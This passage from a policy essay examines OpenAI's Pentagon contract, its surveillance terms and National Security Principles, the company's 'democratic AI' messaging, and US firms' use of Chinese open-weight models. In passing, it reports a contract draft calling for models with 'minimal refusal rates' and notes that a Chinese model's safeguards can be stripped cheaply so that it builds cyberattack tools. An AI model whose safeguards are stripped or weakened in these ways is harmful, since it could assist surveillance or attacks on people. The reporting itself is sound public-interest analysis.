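That was wrong. Two Pentagon agencies have acknowledged buying such data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and didn't believe it needed a warrant, and the National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed in 2024 that it bought browsing data. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* also cites a declassified 2022 intelligence report on such purchases. Senator Ron Wyden, who had exposed several of the programs, told the outlet that anyone who denied they were happening "simply doesn't know what they're talking about". Mulligan's mistake is hard to explain given her work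 on the Snowden leaks. She may have been thinking of the strict rules on spying inside the United States, but the question was about purchases, which the agencies' lawyers treat differently.

She later conceded to Transformer, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets." But she said the contract banned mass domestic surveillance as a binding condition of use. She didn't respond when the reporter asked where the contract said so. She also told Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, that the contract excluded intelligence work under Title 50, the part of federal law that covers most NSA and CIA activity. Nolan notes that this exclusion would still leave agencies like the Defense Intelligence Agency free to analyze purchased data under Title 10, which governs the military.

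Mulligan had promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the contract. On March 3 she told one critic she had no obligation to share its wording, and said she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards. Companies often can't publish defense contracts in full, and OpenAI had by then released several clauses. But because she had made a false statement about the law, she was in a poor position to ask people to trust her about the rest of the contract.

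### The amended terms

On March 2 OpenAI published new wording that prohibited the Pentagon from having the system "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including deliberate tracking or monitoring with purchased personal data. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also affirmed that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* reported that the parties had not yet formally signed the changes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that rushing out the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Brown, too, said the first version had left "legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

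This was an improvement because it covered the data over which Anthropic's talks had broken down, but its wording was still open to dispute. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the word "intentional" would excuse anyone who could call the surveillance accidental. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers on citizens as "surveillance" at all. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said that only releasing the contract would settle the matter.

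OpenAI's technical controls could make the wording less important if they block uses that a Pentagon lawyer might approve. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, pointed out in Transformer that outsiders didn't know whether the controls or the wording would prevail if the controls blocked a lawful use. Altman reportedly told employees that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology.

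The episode is some evidence against Mulligan's view that trust has to come first. The Pentagon signed before the public had seen any terms, and public distrust then led to better protection for Americans within three days. Despite the dispute, millions of Pentagon staff were using AI by September.

### The National Security Principles

OpenAI did its more careful thinking after the deal. On July 8, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) announced National Security Principles that also cover its existing Pentagon work. David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped run the process, and OpenAI held listening sessions for its staff. The company also backed legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, saying companies should not settle such questions alone.

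Under the principles, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade the law or oversight. OpenAI will consider not only whether a human is "in the loop" but also whether reviewers have the time and understanding to overrule a system, since people tend to defer to machines.

But the principles allow much that Mulligan had wanted to put off. They do not rule out offensive operations or help with targeting, though targeting systems get "heightened scrutiny". A human does not have to approve every action, provided that people have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration. In January 2024 OpenAI had told The Washington Times that its policy barred customers from using its tools to harm people or develop weapons.

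The surveillance rule still depends on the words "unauthorized or unconstrained", and unlike the March amendment it doesn't mention purchased data. OpenAI will interpret the principles case by case and share the precedents with its own staff, so outsiders may never see how it decides what to allow. But in August it promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits to government oversight bodies, which could help them check those decisions.

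### The agreement since September

The Pentagon agreement remains in force, and by September neither side had published the full contract. That month The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) revealed a contract document that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". These would be custom models for national security, much like those Mulligan had proposed at Aspen. OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase, but it had not produced the correct version when the article appeared.

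The February 27 amendment, which The Intercept also obtained, lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight". The xAI and Google papers released so far have no such section, although The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts. Anthropic's position has improved since a federal judge overturned its supply-chain designation in late August.

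In June OpenAI hired Sarah Yager as its first human rights and responsible deployment lead. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*, she had international experts test the models on high-stakes military questions, and engineers adjusted the models in response. Yager said nobody had done this before, so this testing came months after OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. Forlini also cites a September CNN report that the US military nearly targeted a Chinese military ship because of a false AI-generated intelligence report. The article doesn't identify the model, but Mulligan's advice at Aspen, to test more before relying on AI in war, was meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

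## Democratic values in her argument and in OpenAI's message

When Mulligan talks about democracies, she usually means countries where the public has to be won over before AI can spread. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, have promoted "democratic AI" since 2024, meaning AI that the United States and its partners build on democratic principles, as opposed to AI shaped by authoritarian governments. Mulligan comes closest to this message when she discusses the values inside AI models, though she never used the word "democratic" at Aspen.

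### The values inside a model

An audience member at Aspen asked who chooses a model's values, and mentioned the recent troubles of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the Aspen Security Forum transcript, Mulligan replied that "it's the AI companies themselves" and that there is no real regulation or oversight. She then recommended the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. She said the difference between building on American and Chinese AI is that "we're being transparent about the values we're instilling" and the Chinese are not.

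OpenAI first published the Model Spec in May 2024. It gives OpenAI's rules priority over a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions priority over a user's. It also covers what a model should refuse to do and how it should handle disputed subjects. Outsiders can therefore compare a model's behavior with what OpenAI intended, though a model can fall short of those aims. The document also includes little about the data and training behind any particular model. OpenAI's government work is even less open, and The Intercept had to sue the Pentagon to see the contract documents.

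China's government is quite open about the values it demands of AI. Rules in force since August 2023 require AI services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese developers disclose much less about how they train a model to comply, so users mostly have to infer this from its answers.

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing center, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu reported in early 2026 that Chinese models refused questions about Chinese politics far more often than American ones, and gave shorter and less accurate answers when they did reply. Mulligan is right that building on a Chinese model can bring Beijing's political views into a product. How much that matters depends on the use, since few people will ask a travel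 app, for example, about Chinese politics.

At Aspen, Mulligan named Chinese and open-source models together as a risk, but open weights are also a kind of transparency. Outsiders can test Qwen without Alibaba's permission, and a skilled team can change it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with OpenAI's best models. OpenAI's Model Spec does explain what the company is trying to achieve, though, which a model's weights don't reveal. A careful buyer would want both, and OpenAI moved some way toward that less than three weeks after the panel, when it released two open-weight models.

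Mulligan's admission about oversight is a bigger problem for the idea that American models are democratic. She said OpenAI published the Model Spec because society should debate these values, but the company can ignore that debate. Elected officials have begun to intervene, though not always in reassuring ways. Six days after the panel, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The state laws that OpenAI now supports, such as California's SB 53, mostly concern catastrophic risks and safety incidents. So her description of who chooses the values is still largely correct.

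### Chinese models in American companies

Mulligan worried about Chinese models spreading in developing countries, but they are also spreading in the United States. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) reported on three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Airbnb's assistant handles roughly 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and Airbnb runs its customized versions of Qwen on American infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

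American companies that use Chinese models do so mostly to save money. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House committees quoted the company's explanation that Qwen was "fast and cheap". Their investigation found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. This is good evidence that a country can have the most advanced models and still lose customers at home to its rival.

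The committees' chairmen share Mulligan's concern about values. They write that a company that adopts a model also takes on its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". Their more concrete worries are about dependence and security. Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The chairmen also cite an American developer's finding that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its maker had held back from general release five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars for computing can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards.

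A company can also download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, so customers may never learn that they are using a Chinese model. In that case, a published statement of the model's values would not help them. One of the chairmen's 12 recommendations is an AI "bill of materials", a list of the components inside an AI product.

The report also shows that two of Mulligan's goals, adoption and diffusion, can conflict. Airbnb's use of Qwen is a success for adoption because an American company is using AI on a large scale, but the AI is Chinese, so it is a failure for diffusion. A complete ban on cheap Chinese models would slow adoption. The chairmen would bar Chinese models only from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want a program to build American open-weight models. That seems a sensible compromise, provided the American models are cheap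 enough.

### OpenAI's message since 2024

Altman introduced the idea of democratic AI to a wide audience in a Washington Post op-ed in July 2024. He wrote that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian governments would shape AI, with "no third option" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He wanted better security, many more data centers and power plants, a policy on exports and foreign investment, and new institutions to set norms. In an October statement on national security, OpenAI (2024) said democracies should keep leading AI development, guided by "freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". It proposed fairly tame government work, such as logistics, translation and studying how to reduce civilian harm.

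Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a veteran of the Clinton White House, made the message more combative. In an early 2025 interview with the Brunswick Review, the magazine of a public relations firm, he described a "zero-sum game" in which $175 billion of infrastructure money would go to projects backed by either the United States or China. He said that "infrastructure is destiny" and measured the two countries' strength by chips, data and energy.

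In March 2025 Lehane (2025) sent the White House OpenAI's proposals for the government's AI Action Plan. He defined democratic AI by three principles:

- a free market with fair competition
- freedom for developers and users to direct AI as they see fit, within common safety standards
- no government use of AI to amass power, control citizens or coerce other states

Lehane asked for relief from state AI laws, the right to train models on copyrighted work, and help financing data centers. He also proposed sorting countries into three tiers. China and its close partners would be in the lowest tier and cut off from American AI. He called DeepSeek "state-controlled", although a private Chinese hedge fund had founded and financed it.

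Most of Mulligan's program appears in the last of Lehane's five chapters. He called AI adoption in federal agencies "unacceptably low" and complained that agencies took 12 to 18 months to approve cloud software as secure, compared with one to three months in business. He also wanted custom models, trained on classified data, for jobs with no commercial market. Mulligan told the Aspen audience much the same four months later. Her advice to government is therefore close to company policy, though she puts adoption first rather than last.

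Two months after that submission, OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers foreign governments local data centers and versions of ChatGPT adapted to their languages and cultures. In return, the partners would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. In a companion paper on security, OpenAI lists as one aim a broad coalition "to promote U.S.-built democratic AI". The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the program as "rooted in democratic values". In October 2025 Lehane warned the White House of an "electron gap" with China and called for 100 gigawatts of new power capacity a year.

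The 2026 documents are less uniform. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, wrote about Chinese repression in an OpenAI newsletter early that year, *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused to help, but the user later asked it to polish a status report, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without it. The user's documents described hundreds of operators running thousands of fake accounts. Baker noted that OpenAI couldn't confirm everything in them and that few people had engaged with the posts.

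By contrast, OpenAI (2026) doesn't mention China in the public policy agenda it published in June. It discusses safety, children, jobs and energy, and asks Congress to require federal evaluations of the most capable models. Lehane's latest memo, from November, is also about American politics. *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lehane compared supporting a moratorium on data centers to voting for the Iraq war in 2002.

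### Compute or use

Mulligan and the leadership agree that the United States should stay ahead of China, but they emphasize different things:

| | Mulligan | OpenAI's leadership |
|---|---|---|
| The advantage | Wide use of AI, which depends on trust | The best models and the computing power behind them |
| Main remedy | Give people AI and redesign their work around it | Build data centers, chips and power plants |
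| China | A country that trusts AI more and may use it faster | An authoritarian state that marshals resources and exports its AI |
| Allies | Little detail | Partners that host data centers and invest in Stargate |
| Government | A user of AI that examines models before release | A financier, customer and promoter, and since June 2026 a mandatory evaluator |

OpenAI's leadership largely leaves trust out of its account. When Lehane listed China's strategic advantages in March 2025, he named its power to marshal resources, its Belt and Road infrastructure program, and its developers' freedom from American state laws and Western copyright rules. He did not mention the Chinese public's enthusiasm for AI, which is central to Mulligan's argument.

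Mulligan's argument and OpenAI's message have since moved closer. In a May 2026 letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026) wrote that the American lead "will matter only if the United States can deploy AI" for its security and values, a claim close to Mulligan's own. But his remedy was still computing power. He proposed a dedicated government supply of chips, data centers and energy, similar to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, and called it "the bridge between frontier capability and government adoption". His example was Los Alamos, which could run OpenAI's o3 model quickly because it already had a suitable supercomputer.

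Lehane has a point about classified work. He cited a report that the White House had just approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI. But GenAI.mil attracted two million weekly users without such a reserve, and more chips won't help an office that hasn't changed how it works. The two remedies are compatible, and which one an agency needs first depends on whether it already has secure computers that can run the models.

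Baker wrote that the advantage will go to whoever builds the most capable systems and also to "whoever sets the defaults", meaning the norms and safeguards for using AI. Like Mulligan, she thinks capability is not enough, but she is more concerned with how people use AI than with how many do.

OpenAI has also come to support more government scrutiny. In March 2025, Lehane wanted companies to work with federal evaluators on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Mulligan called for more routine previews that July, and 11 months later the company asked for mandatory evaluations. Farrell (2026) reports in *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* that OpenAI wanted civilian officials, not the NSA, to be in charge of oversight.

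OpenAI's leadership proposes much more for allies than Mulligan does. Lehane proposed a compact under which allied countries would share capital, supply chains and security standards, and OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) compares this kind of cooperation to the financial system that the United States and Europe built together. But it would mostly tie allies more closely to American suppliers, which worries many Europeans.

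Others besides OpenAI make the adoption argument. Chhabra of Anthropic raised it before Mulligan did at Aspen. He had previously coordinated technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council, and he summed up that administration's 2024 memorandum on AI as "Thou shalt adopt frontier AI". Anthropic, like OpenAI, sells to the government, so its agreement proves little. The Biden White House's support counts for more because it had no models to sell.

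### The charge of self-interest

Critics say that "democratic AI" is mainly a way to sell OpenAI's products. Days after OpenAI for Countries began, Hendrix (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"* that Altman had just told the Senate, "we want the whole world on the US stack", from chips to applications. Hendrix doubted that working closely with the Trump administration was the best way to promote democracy. The Internet Governance Project (2025) wrote of the March proposals that by alignment with democratic values "OpenAI means 'using our product.'"

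OpenAI's definition supports some of this. Free markets are the first of Lehane's three principles, yet democracies disagree widely about how far to regulate markets, and light regulation suits OpenAI. The Emirati deal is harder to defend. The Intercept noted in June 2025 that Stargate's investors included the government of Abu Dhabi, an absolute monarchy. When the reporter asked how this fitted with democratic values, OpenAI referred to an op-ed in which Lehane promised that "authoritarian regimes would be excluded". An absolute monarchy seems to fall under that exclusion. A former employee told The Intercept that the company's talk of national security was "sucking up to the administration". Another source guessed that closeness to the government was partly a way to avoid nationalization. Both sources were anonymous, so their remarks suggest what the company's motives might be but don't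 prove them.

Schaake, a Stanford researcher and former member of the European Parliament, raised a different objection in the Financial Times' *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’*. She warned of the leverage Washington would have if it could switch off AI around the world. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic a year later made this risk more than theoretical. At Aspen, Charlie Dent, a former Republican congressman on Mulligan's panel, was candid about the attraction of American systems: "so we can control the systems and our values."

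The best reply is that a company can profit from a policy that is also right, and that American AI companies answer to democratic institutions. A journalist's lawsuit made the Pentagon's contracts public, a federal judge overturned Anthropic's supply-chain designation, and public anger pushed OpenAI to improve its surveillance terms within days. People in China have far weaker means of challenging their government's use of AI. This is a strong reason to prefer that powerful AI develop under American law, but it doesn't show that a model is democratic because an American company made it, or that buying one makes a monarchy a democratic partner.

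Some of the criticism applies to Mulligan too. She has the same commercial interest, and at Aspen she called for seeing the spread of Chinese models "through a strategic competition lens", which is Lehane's message in other words. Her claim about transparency is the part of her case most open to criticism, because it treats a real merit of OpenAI, publishing the Model Spec, as a general difference between the United States and China. She acknowledged at Aspen that American companies handle values differently, "some of them a lot differently".

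Her argument about adoption is less vulnerable because it doesn't depend on American models having better values. Even if every model had the same values, it would still matter whether agencies used AI well. Her argument also doesn't depend on OpenAI, since an agency could follow most of her advice with models from Anthropic or Google.
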